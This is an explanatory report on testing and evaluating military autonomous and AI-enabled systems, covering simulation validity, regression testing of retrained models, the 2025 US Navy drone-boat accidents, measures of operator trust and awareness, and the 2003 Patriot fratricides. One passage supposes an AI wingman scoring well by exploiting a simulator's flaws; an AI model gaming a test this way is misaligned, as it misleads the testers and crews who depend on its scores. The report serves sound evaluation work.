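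CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give contractors and testers common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared threat models. This would avoid duplicated work and leave fewer tools to validate. But if a shared model were wrong about an enemy missile, the same error would appear in both the training and the test. Testers could reduce this risk by withholding a separate threat model from developers, as they are supposed to do with independent test data.

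### Many imperfect trials or a few live ones

Defenders of simulation can reply that a few live trials are poor evidence too. Suppose an agent really evades 90 per cent of missiles. Ten live trials would estimate this with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) = 0.095

or 9.5 percentage points. A simulator that puts the figure at 93 per cent is wrong by only three points, and after 100,000 runs it has almost no random error. Testers would need about 100 live trials to do as well.

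The arithmetic is right, but it depends on knowing that the simulator is off by only three points. Ten live trials scored as hits or misses can't establish that, because they would reliably reveal only errors of about 20 points or more.

Engineers can learn much more from the same ten flights by recreating each one in the simulator and comparing the simulated and real speed, turn rate and timing second by second. They can also use simulation, as the guidebook suggests, to find the live tests that would add the most knowledge. Good candidates would be conditions where two simulators give different results, or where a small change to the model reverses the result.

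Simulation is particularly good for finding failures. If an agent flies into a simulated hillside, testers can investigate whether it would do so in reality. This is useful even if the simulator isn't accurate on average. A simulated record without failures is weaker evidence, because the simulator may lack whatever would cause a failure in reality.

Many simulated trials combined with well-chosen live ones are better than a few live trials alone when engineers can measure the relevant physics. But if the result depends on an enemy weapon that nobody has measured, extra simulated runs reduce only the random error, which was already small.

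### What an operator can infer

Suppose instructors tell a pilot that an AI wingman evaded 97 per cent of missiles in a million simulated engagements. The pilot can reasonably infer that this version is better than one that scored 80 per cent in the same simulator, unless its higher score comes from exploiting the simulator's flaws. But 97 per cent is not the wingman's chance of surviving a real missile. To estimate that, the pilot would have to know which parts of the test were live, where the missile model came from, and whether the live flights used the same version of the software.

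Model practices published by CNAS (2024) call for test plans to specify when and how much testers will use simulation, and how they will validate it. Crews would benefit from a short version of this information in their manuals. For the missile-evasion agents, it might state that the aircraft's movements were tested in flight, but its survival was tested only in simulation.

Pilots may also get to know the AI through simulation. Shield AI told The Aviationist that it puts digital copies of its AI pilots into the simulators where human pilots train, and the Pentagon's guidebook favours combining testing with training from an early stage. Practising this way should make the AI more predictable to the people flying beside it. But if the training simulator has the same errors as the one used to develop the AI, pilots will learn to expect behaviour that does not occur in the air. Instructors could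 counter this by showing trainees recordings of live flights in which the AI behaved differently than it had in simulation.

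## Software updates, learning in service and groups of systems

A test result describes one version of a system, in the conditions tested and alongside the other machines present. If any of these changes, part of the result may no longer apply. This problem predates AI, since a new engine could change how an aircraft handled. But engineers can now change a machine's behaviour overnight without altering anything its crew can see.

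| What changes | Evidence that usually still holds | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Software or a model, through an update | Tests of unchanged hardware, and of software the update cannot affect | The changed part and whatever depends on it; for a retrained model, every important condition |
| The model, through learning in service | Tests of the hardware and of any separate safety monitor | The model in its present state, and how well it adapts |
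| The mission or the enemy's tactics | All earlier measurements, but only for the old conditions | Every function that depends on the new conditions |
| The other systems nearby | Tests of each system alone | Tasks, space and communications that the systems share |

Even the evidence in the middle column can become outdated. If new software makes an aircraft turn more sharply, old tests of wing strength may not cover the new loads, although the wing itself is unchanged.

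### Regression testing and retrained models

In regression testing, engineers repeat tests that a system has already passed, to check that a change hasn't broken anything. With ordinary software, they can trace which parts use the changed code and choose the tests accordingly. The Department of Defense recommends isolating critical code from the rest, which should also reduce the number of tests to repeat.

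A fault in one basic component can bring down an aircraft even if the software that chooses its tactics has tested well. A YFQ-42, a prototype of the uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed ones, crashed in April 2026. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the manufacturer's president blamed a newly designed autopilot.

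Retraining a learned component is harder to check, because it can change the model's answers in every condition at once. Suppose 90 per cent of the training images for a mine-hunting sonar show rocky seabed and 10 per cent show silt. The training procedure reduces the average error:

E = 0.9 × E(rock) + 0.1 × E(silt)

At each step it moves the model's internal numbers a little way against the gradient of E, which is the direction in which E rises fastest. If h is the step size, the error on silt changes by approximately

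-h × [gradient of E(silt) · gradient of E]

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the error on silt falls. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, and the error on silt rises while the average error falls. This can happen because the model uses the same internal numbers for both kinds of seabed.

In this invented example, testers show both versions of the recogniser the same 1,000 images.

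| Seabed | Images | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 900 | 792 (88%) | 873 (97%) |
| Silt | 100 | 94 (94%) | 64 (64%) |
| All | 1,000 | 886 (88.6%) | 937 (93.7%) |

Overall accuracy rises by five percentage points, so a programme manager who saw only the bottom row would approve the update. But in a harbour where 80 per cent of the seabed is silt, accuracy would fall from about 93 per cent to 71 per cent. Version 2 is more accurate only where silt makes up less than about 23 per cent of the images.

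Testers can catch this by setting a minimum score for each condition and comparing the versions image by image. Suppose version 2 gets 33 silt images wrong that version 1 got right, and corrects only three of version 1's mistakes. If the two versions were equally good in silt, chance would produce such a lopsided split about once in 4.4 million comparisons. But if the test set had only ten silt images, testers might see three new mistakes and no corrections, which chance would produce one time in four. A regression test therefore needs enough images of rare conditions to detect the damage.

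Repeating every test for every version would be slow, so testers would like to reuse some old results. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) develops Bayesian methods for combining evidence from different kinds of test. With the power prior, a common Bayesian technique, analysts count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If they give a weight of 0.4 to 299 faultless trials of version 1, those trials count as about 120. Testers then need roughly 180 faultless trials of version 2, instead of 299, to exclude a 1 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

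The weight given to old results is difficult to justify for a retrained model. The new images alone put version 2's accuracy in silt at 64 per cent. Giving the old silt results a weight of 0.4 would raise that estimate to 73 per cent and hide part of the problem that the retest was meant to find.

### Models that learn in service

Some models can keep changing after deployment without a developer's involvement. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. In its example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but it could affect how the vehicle crosses other brown terrain. A test result for such a vehicle describes it only as it was when tested.

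A model that keeps learning in service may drift from the performance its users need, or overwrite nearly all of its original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Its ability to handle rare emergencies is especially vulnerable because months of routine patrols provide no practice in them. If every vehicle learns separately, 50 vehicles that were identical when tested will end up running 50 different models, and testing one will provide less and less information about the others.

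A force could instead collect data from the vehicles, retrain one model at base, test it and send it to all of them. The model would then change only through ordinary updates, but the vehicles couldn't adapt during a mission. The department warns that an enemy may be able to exploit a system that never adapts. The risk of letting a system learn during a mission may be acceptable for a radio that learns to avoid jamming, but it almost certainly isn't for a weapon that learns which people to shoot at.

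### New missions and enemy tactics

A test result can also go out of date when the machine stays the same but the conditions it is used in change. The department gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for a minor conflict, but is then needed in a war where the enemy blocks GPS. Earlier tests of its engine and camera are still useful, but testers have to re-examine its navigation and anything else that relies on knowing the aircraft's position. Similarly, a vehicle built for American roads might have to drive on the left in the United Kingdom.

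Commanders may use a system in a mission it can't handle, or leave it behind when it would have worked. Slow and outdated retesting makes the second mistake more likely.

A change in enemy tactics, such as a new decoy, is harder to catch than a software update. Engineers know when they release an update and can schedule tests for it, but the first sign of a new tactic may be a distribution shift in the sensor data or an unexplained run of failures, so someone has to watch for both.

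### Autonomous systems that disagree

Wallin's CNAS study *Lessons in Learning* (2025) begins with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank, and a commander sends two loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and then crash into it) from different manufacturers. One classifies the target as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from referring the decision to a human, their batteries are running low, and the target is about to move.

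The two drones could exchange their classifications without error and still have no agreed rule for choosing between them. One rule is to strike only if both identify an enemy. If each drone mistakes a friendly carrier for an enemy 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will do so only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if each recognises a real tank 90 per cent of the time, both will recognise it only 81 per cent of the time, so more tanks will escape. An enemy could also stop the strike by fooling just one drone. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, when both drones are looking at the same camouflage.

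Human crews have similar disagreements, but they share training and procedures, and they can improvise. Autonomous systems cannot rely on such informal coordination, as CNAS (2025) notes in its announcement of the study, so developers have to program coordination in advance. Wallin recommends behavioural standards that would cover how machines act around one another as well as how they exchange data. For example, a standard might specify which aircraft gives way or when one must hold its fire. He also wants the services to connect programmes whose systems will fight together, and test authorities to certify that those systems are compatible.

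The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such conflicts will occur. The recommendations still make sense and apply to systems with or without AI, but certification will be laborious. Ten types of system form 45 pairs. If each type has three software versions in service, there are 405 pairings between versions of different types, and every update creates more.

### Drone-boat trials in 2025 and later tests

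In May 2025, US Navy sailors were trying to launch 30 autonomous drone boats running Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril, when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post quoting a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that personnel worked until nine the next morning towing them to shore. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The quoted account doesn't give a root cause.

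Idling is a sensible fallback for a single boat that cannot determine what to do, but a group of idle boats is a hazard to everything around it. Tests of single boats can greatly understate this danger, because a fault in shared software could stop many boats at once. If each of 30 boats instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping, five or more would stop together only about once in 86,000 launches of the group.

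On 23 June an autonomous boat under tow in a California harbour capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. The Navy's preliminary investigation found that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, but the Navy did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were …* (2026), safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomy mode. In that mode, L3Harris's software required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the boat it was tied to.

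The distance rule is reasonable at sea but dangerous when a tow rope connects two boats. The captain had no way to take control. Other crews rescued him, and he was not seriously injured. The exercise stopped for a safety review. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

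In July a boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, identified the manufacturers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called the collision apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

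The cause of the collision is less certain. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. Neither the Navy nor the Pentagon confirmed this. The Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The Navy's drone-boat buying unit also came under review after a series of setbacks.

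Analysts can look for some of these hazards before a trial by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They map who or what can command each part of a system, then ask what would happen if each command were missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The method should lead them to ask what would happen if someone unlocked autonomy during a tow, though that is easy to see in hindsight. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case in which experts used the method on an aircraft controlled by a neural network, after it had been through the mandatory safety processes. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and the method doesn't estimate how likely an accident is.

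Later news has been better. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported that one of the Navy's drone boats had left on its first deployment by late October 2026. But in June, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reported that GAO auditors saw a need for the Navy to improve how it develops these systems.

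Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that uncrewed fighters running Shield AI's software flew in formation and carried out long-range combat tactics for the first time. This is progress, but aircraft running one company's software are an easier case than Wallin's mismatched munitions. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force also planned to try its fighter drones with crewed aircraft in a large exercise called Emerald Flag.

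### Operators after an update

An operator's mental model can go out of date along with the test result. In the sonar example, an operator who had worked with version 1 would have learned to trust it in silt and trust it less over rock. Suppose this operator has time to recheck 100 of the 1,000 images and corrects every mistake in them. With version 1, rechecking rock images removes about 12 of the 114 mistakes. If the operator keeps rechecking rock images with version 2, that removes only about three of the 63 mistakes, while rechecking the silt images would remove 36.

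The operator is better off with version 2 across this mix of conditions, but a commander in a silted harbour should keep version 1. That commander could know this only if testers reported the results for silt separately. Crews need to know where an update made performance worse, and a note announcing "improved accuracy" would mislead them. They also need to know which version each machine is running, since a unit may use both on the same day.

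### Testing and monitoring after acceptance

After a force has taken delivery of a system, testers log data from its use, collect feedback from crews, run realistic scenarios and attack the system to find weaknesses. The Department of Defense expects this post-acceptance testing to reveal problems that appear only in operations and to improve training. It also recommends monitoring AI models continuously to identify regressions and decide when to retrain them.

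Testing and logging need staff, computing and analysis for as long as the system is in service, and the tests may interrupt operations. The logs are also sensitive, since an enemy who obtained them might learn where the system fails.

Monitoring also detects false alarms more easily than missed targets. A crew that investigates a false alarm soon knows it was false, but a mine that the sonar missed does not appear in the log. Even visible failures can take time to interpret. If the failure rate is still 1 per cent, three or more failures in the next 100 encounters would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time, while 30 or more in the next 1,000 would be very unlikely.

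In 2023 the operational test office made testing weapons "built to change over time" one of its main aims, and Freeman and colleagues worked on evaluating AI while it is in use. The 2025 reorganisation closed two directorates, including the one that sponsored their work. Other offices may continue the work, but the closure came as the department was preparing to update its systems more often.

### Whether faster updates are safer

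Frequent updates also repair faults sooner. A known fault that causes one failure a week will cause about 26 failures if the next release is six months away, but two if it is two weeks away. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that choices about software development helped to cause accidents, including the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS McCain, by setting users up to fail. This provides some indirect support for closer contact between developers and users, but it doesn't establish that frequent releases would have prevented the accidents.

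More frequent releases do not necessarily increase the time a system spends with serious faults, even though each release can introduce new ones. Suppose each release has a 5 per cent chance of adding a serious fault, and engineers always remove it in the next release. The system will contain such a fault 5 per cent of the time whether releases are yearly or monthly, because monthly releases add faults twelve times as often but each fault lasts a twelfth as long. Monthly releases also remove older faults sooner.

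The advantage disappears if engineers cut tests to meet the monthly schedule and the 5 per cent rises to 20. It also depends on someone noticing each fault within a month, which is doubtful for a rare failure or a missed mine. Crews may also have to revise their mental models twelve times a year. A sensible compromise would be to release urgent repairs as soon as they pass regression testing and hold back other changes in behaviour until crews have had time to train with them.

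## Measuring how well operators and machines work together

Operational testers judge a crew and its equipment as a unit, but a mission score alone can't show how well the two work together. Suppose a supervisor watches four uncrewed vehicles for an hour without touching the controls, and all four arrive safely. The supervisor may have followed every decision and seen no reason to step in, or may have stopped paying attention after ten minutes. Testers can continuously record how a gunner tracks a target by hand, but a good supervisor may do nothing visible for most of a mission.

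Besides the mission result, testers need to measure the crew's workload, its awareness of the situation, its mental model of the machine, and when it relies on the machine. They have usable measures for all of these, though each measure has a serious weakness.

### Mission results and workload

Testers can record missions completed, losses and time taken. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also suggests scoring how well the team met the commander's intent. To find out what a human supervisor contributes, testers can run the same missions with and without one, but this takes many missions. If the machine succeeds 85 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with a supervisor, testers would need nearly 700 missions each way for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

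A good result doesn't prove that the crew understood what was happening. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out that situation awareness makes good decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and they advise testers not to infer awareness from performance alone.

Workload is the effort that a task requires of the operator. Testers usually measure it by questionnaire. In the best known, the NASA Task Load Index, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It takes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the mission, but it relies on memory and can hide short peaks. If a supervisor's workload is 20 out of 100 for 55 minutes and 95 for the last five, the average is 26, even though the outcome of the mission may depend on those five minutes.

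A low workload score is also ambiguous in supervisory control, because an operator who has stopped following the machine may truthfully report that the work was easy. Testers can add a side task, such as acknowledging a light, and time the responses. Slow responses suggest that the operator has little attention to spare, but the side task adds to the workload.

### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

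Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening. Green and colleagues use a model by Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, that divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor might perceive that a vehicle has stopped, understand that it stopped because it cannot classify an object in the road, and project that the convoy behind it will soon bunch up and become an easy target.

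Full automation seems to reduce operators' understanding of a situation. In Endsley's 1995 study, operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none.

Endsley also devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Testers freeze a simulation at random moments, hide the displays and ask the operator factual questions, such as which vehicle is closest to the enemy. They check the answers against the simulation's record. In an alternative called SPAM, the simulation keeps running. The operator sees that a question is waiting and accepts it at a quiet moment, and testers time how long a correct answer takes.

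Green and colleagues report that both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well. They cite two meta-analyses as evidence, one by Endsley and the other by a separate team.

Neither method suits a field test that has to resemble combat, because testers can't freeze a live enemy force and crews in battle wouldn't be interrupted with questions. Green and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the operational test, less than a day, for some crews to fly or fight a more controlled mission with pauses for questions. Testers could also use a simulator.

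Most operational tests rely on surveys instead. The Situational Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to rate their understanding, the demands on their attention, and how much attention they had available. Its usual formula is

awareness = understanding - (demand - supply)

An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand on attention at 6 and supply of attention at 4 scores 3. If the next mission is easier and demand falls to 3, the score doubles to 6, although the understanding rating has not changed. Critics therefore say that SART largely measures workload. According to Green and colleagues, it predicts mission performance only weakly and does not predict how well people answer factual questions.

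They also propose a measure that would fit more naturally into an exercise. Commanders already list the facts they most need about the enemy and the terrain. Testers could record what share of those facts a crew reports, how accurately, and how quickly. They stress that nobody has validated this measure yet. Testers would also need to use it carefully with AI-enabled systems, because if the software drafts the report, a correct report doesn't show that the operator understood it.

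Physiological measures might avoid interrupting operators. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain signals from 29 people and used light to track blood oxygen in the brains of 24 as participants performed a complex task and monitored automation. Such equipment is often expensive, the data are private health information, and researchers don't fully understand how the signals relate to what a person knows.

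### Predicting the machine's next action

An operator can know where a vehicle is without knowing what it will do next. To test an operator's mental model of a machine, testers can pause a simulation or recording just before the machine makes a decision and ask the operator what it will do, why, and how sure they are. The testers then compare the prediction with what the machine does.

Overall scores on this test can mislead in the same way as a recogniser's accuracy. If the vehicle carries on along its route after 90 of 100 pauses, an operator who always predicts that it will carry on scores 90 per cent without foreseeing any of the changes. Testers should report scores for the changes separately and choose some pauses near the edge of the operating envelope. They should also ask operators to explain their predictions, since an operator may predict correctly from a wrong idea of how the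 machine works. Operators may also learn about the machine from the questions, so crews who have taken this test may no longer be typical users.

A more basic difficulty is that testers can mark an operator's predictions only if they know how the machine behaves. They can ask the operator to sort conditions into those where the machine works, those where it fails, and those where nobody knows. If the test programme never covered snow, the correct answer for snow is "nobody knows". An operator who confidently predicts success in snow has a poor mental model, even if the machine later turns out to work there.

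### When the operator should accept or reject

An operator relies on a system appropriately by accepting its correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. In a hypothetical trial, a decision aid for air defence crews labels each of 200 small radar contacts as a drone or a bird, and 160 of the labels are correct.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System right (160) | Appropriate: 88 | Under-reliance: 72 |
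| System wrong (40) | Over-reliance: 6 | Appropriate: 34 |

The crews relied on the system appropriately in 88 + 34 = 122 cases, or 61 per cent. They accepted 55 per cent of the right answers and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. The difference of 40 percentage points is a simple measure of discrimination, or how well the crews told right answers from wrong ones.

The manufacturer then gives the aid a more polished display, and testers repeat the trial with similar crews and contacts.

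| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated trust, out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Right answers accepted | 88 of 160 (55%) | 136 of 160 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 40 (15%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Appropriate decisions | 122 of 200 (61%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 40 points |

Trust has risen sharply, but the crews are no better at spotting the aid's mistakes. They accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, and d′, the standard measure of discrimination in signal detection theory, is unchanged at about 1.16. The share of appropriate decisions has improved only because the aid is usually right. A crew that accepted every answer without looking would do slightly better still, at 80 per cent.

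If the aid is right in a proportion a of cases, and the crew accepts a proportion h of right answers and f of wrong ones, then

appropriate decisions = a × h + (1 - a) × (1 - f)

Suppose the enemy introduces a drone that flies like a bird, and the aid's accuracy falls from 80 to 30 per cent. If the crews keep the same habits, those with the old display would make appropriate decisions 76 per cent of the time, and those with the new display 64 per cent. Even at the original accuracy, the new display is the worse choice if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Testers should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

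This measure also has limits. Testers have to know the truth about every contact. An operator who accepts the machine's answer may have reached the same conclusion independently. Testers sometimes record the operator's own judgement first to check for this, but doing so changes how the crew works. A supervisor of an autonomous vehicle may have no answers to accept or reject. In that case, testers have to record whether the supervisor intervened when necessary, left the vehicle alone otherwise, and acted soon enough to make a difference.

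### What stated trust can add

Trust questionnaires are easy to administer, and a very low score is a useful warning that crews may leave a system switched off. But reported trust does not always match performance. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Forster, Scharine and colleagues describe live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, in which crews operated a crewed vehicle together with an armed, uncrewed one. The teams often reached qualifying gunnery scores while reporting only low to moderate trust.

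The crews may have been too suspicious of machines that worked, or sensibly cautious about prototypes that worked on a gunnery range. The two scores don't show which, because neither measures whether the crews were wary at the right moments.

Another concern, raised in *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025), is that existing questionnaires were developed to measure trust in people or ordinary automation and may miss what is particular to working with an autonomous partner.

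### Official guidance on surveys and teaming

"Surveys are often the only means to evaluate these issues," the operational test office writes in its 2025 annual report, referring to usability and operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. The office promises to promote proper scientific survey design. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, by contrast, calls for a more comprehensive evaluation of teaming than questionnaires can provide, but says the department's models and measures for it are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

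These positions are partly compatible. Frustration is a private feeling, so the obvious way to learn about it is to ask. The test office also left situation awareness, mental models and reliance off its list. But the office is too pessimistic about usability and workload, since testers can count wrong button presses and time responses to a side task. Busy test teams may also read the sentence as permission to use only a questionnaire. Green and colleagues judged that surveys, already the usual method, were inadequate even for the systems of 2023.

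The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI requires more than either document. Test agencies must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. They must also evaluate usability, response time, how often the system does tasks nobody intended, and the quality of the instructions users receive. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team.

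This is a good list, and the items on prediction and unexpected behaviour are close to what an operator most needs. Two entries are odd. "Workload" here means how much work the system can handle, not how hard the operator is working, though the manual separately calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The manual also asks testers to evaluate the "existence of confidence" between user and system. The crews with the new display would do well on that, even though they accepted three times as many wrong answers. Calibrated trust would be a better target. The manual doesn't specify how to measure most of the items on the list or what score is good enough.

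The Pentagon's AI office published a framework in 2024 to help with test planning. The office's website, ai.mil, lists it as a guide to what a test strategy should consider for human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who use it. The office has a separate framework for integrating AI with the rest of a system, so testers plan for human performance separately. The human-systems framework covers AI-enabled capabilities in general, so it can help with the decision aids that the September 2025 guidebook leaves out.

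All this guidance is recent. IDA's *Characterizing Human Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) states that advanced machines intended to partner with humans had never gone through test and evaluation. Testers had evaluated the crews of older automated weapons, such as Patriot, but had little practice with machines that share decisions.

### Late tests, few crews and few surprises

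Tests of operators and machines together tend to come late because crews need a working interface and a fairly stable machine to practise on. Typical users are required only in operational testing, and GAO found that many programmes don't arrange continuous user feedback before then. Green and colleagues call the final operational test the evaluator's last chance to find problems with situation awareness before a system is widely distributed. By then a confusing display may be expensive to change, and a manager may prefer to add a warning to the manual.

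In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the British company Synoptix, propose that engineers start at the design stage, before there is a system to operate, by mapping each exchange between human and machine and listing how it could fail. They illustrate this with an imaginary AI that recommends to air traffic controllers the order in which aircraft should land. They took the idea for the example from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a high workload missed a chance to arrange an earlier landing for an aircraft with a fuel emergency.

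If controllers can't understand the AI's recommendations, they might start to ignore them or might follow them anyway. Engineers can't tell from a diagram which is more likely, but testers could use the list to decide which failures to try in a simulator. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance once the system is in use.

The number of crews is small for more practical reasons. Crews have other duties, each needs training on the new system, and there may be only a few prototypes. The guidebook adds that programmes often have limited resources for measuring human performance, and that the work needs specialised staff.

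A few crews can make thousands of decisions, but they are still a small sample of people. If one crew in five would miss a dangerous failure, there is about a 26 per cent chance that all six crews in a test would catch it. Under the zero-failure formula, which applies to crews as well as machines, testers need 14 crews who all catch the failure to rule out a 20 per cent miss rate with 95 per cent confidence.

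Responses to surprise failures are hard to test because a crew can be surprised only once. After the first planted failure, it will watch for the next, and its members may warn other crews. Live surprises can also be dangerous, so safety officers have good reason to brief everyone in advance. Natural failures are too rare to rely on instead. If an aid is 99 per cent accurate, 200 recommendations will contain about two errors, which is too few to measure how often crews catch them. Getting 40 errors would take about 4,000 recommendations. Testers can plant more errors, but a crew that sees an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than one that sees an error once a month.

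Simulation is the obvious place for these tests, and under the 2024 manual programmes are expected to use it for rare and dangerous conditions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes one promising method, in which researchers disturb a simulated mission and measure how the people and machines behave before, during and after the disturbance. This shows whether the team noticed the problem and how it recovered. The committee judged that such methods still needed development and validation. In the meantime, testers could hide one failure late in a long, otherwise ordinary simulated mission, and analyse each crew's response to it separately from its responses to any later failures.

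### Roles without experienced users

Much of the difficulty in measuring operators' understanding is old. In 1988 Endsley introduced SAGAT, which freezes a simulation to ask operators about the situation. Testers would have trouble freezing a live battle whatever system the crew was operating. Learned components make measurement harder because testers often don't know enough about how the machine behaves to judge whether an operator's predictions are correct.

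A problem more specific to autonomy is that it can create jobs nobody has done before. To write good questions about situation awareness, researchers usually interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions they make, and the information each decision requires. An air force can interview hundreds of fighter pilots, but it may not find anyone who has supervised a dozen uncrewed fighters alone. The guidebook notes the lack of both "existing autonomy operators" and "historic autonomy battles" to learn from.

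Testers usually compare awareness under a new system with awareness under the old one, as Green and colleagues recommend, but a new role may have no old system. It is also unclear who counts as a typical user. Newly trained supervisors may do badly because they are still learning, while people who helped develop the machine may know it far better than later crews will. It would help to test the same people after, say, 10, 50 and 200 hours of practice, and to report those hours with the results.

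Like the first helicopter crews, the first operators of autonomous systems have few predecessors. Armed forces eventually built up experience with helicopters, and they will probably do the same with autonomous systems. The guidebook predicts that the first human-machine teams will change how operators learn from one another. But helicopters changed slowly, so a pilot's experience stayed useful for years. A supervisor's experience with an autonomous system may not last as long if engineers retrain the system every month.

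## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the test findings that did not reach crews

The US Army had operated the Patriot air defence system for 19 years when the Iraq war began in March 2003. US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, they destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake one kind of target for another, but the Army had not included this finding in the crews' training.

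The fullest public account comes from an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general commanding Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the laboratory how his branch had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. A team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes what they found and asks why two decades of human-factors work had missed it. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

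### An automatic mode from nuclear defence

A Patriot battery's computer tracks and classifies each object its radar detects, and displays the result to a crew in a van. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army could tolerate a high risk of error in Safeguard because it would use the system only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's rules were too "brittle" for this, meaning they handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

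That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to control every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army became confident in the automatic mode. By 2002, official guidance had made it the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

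### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

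The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

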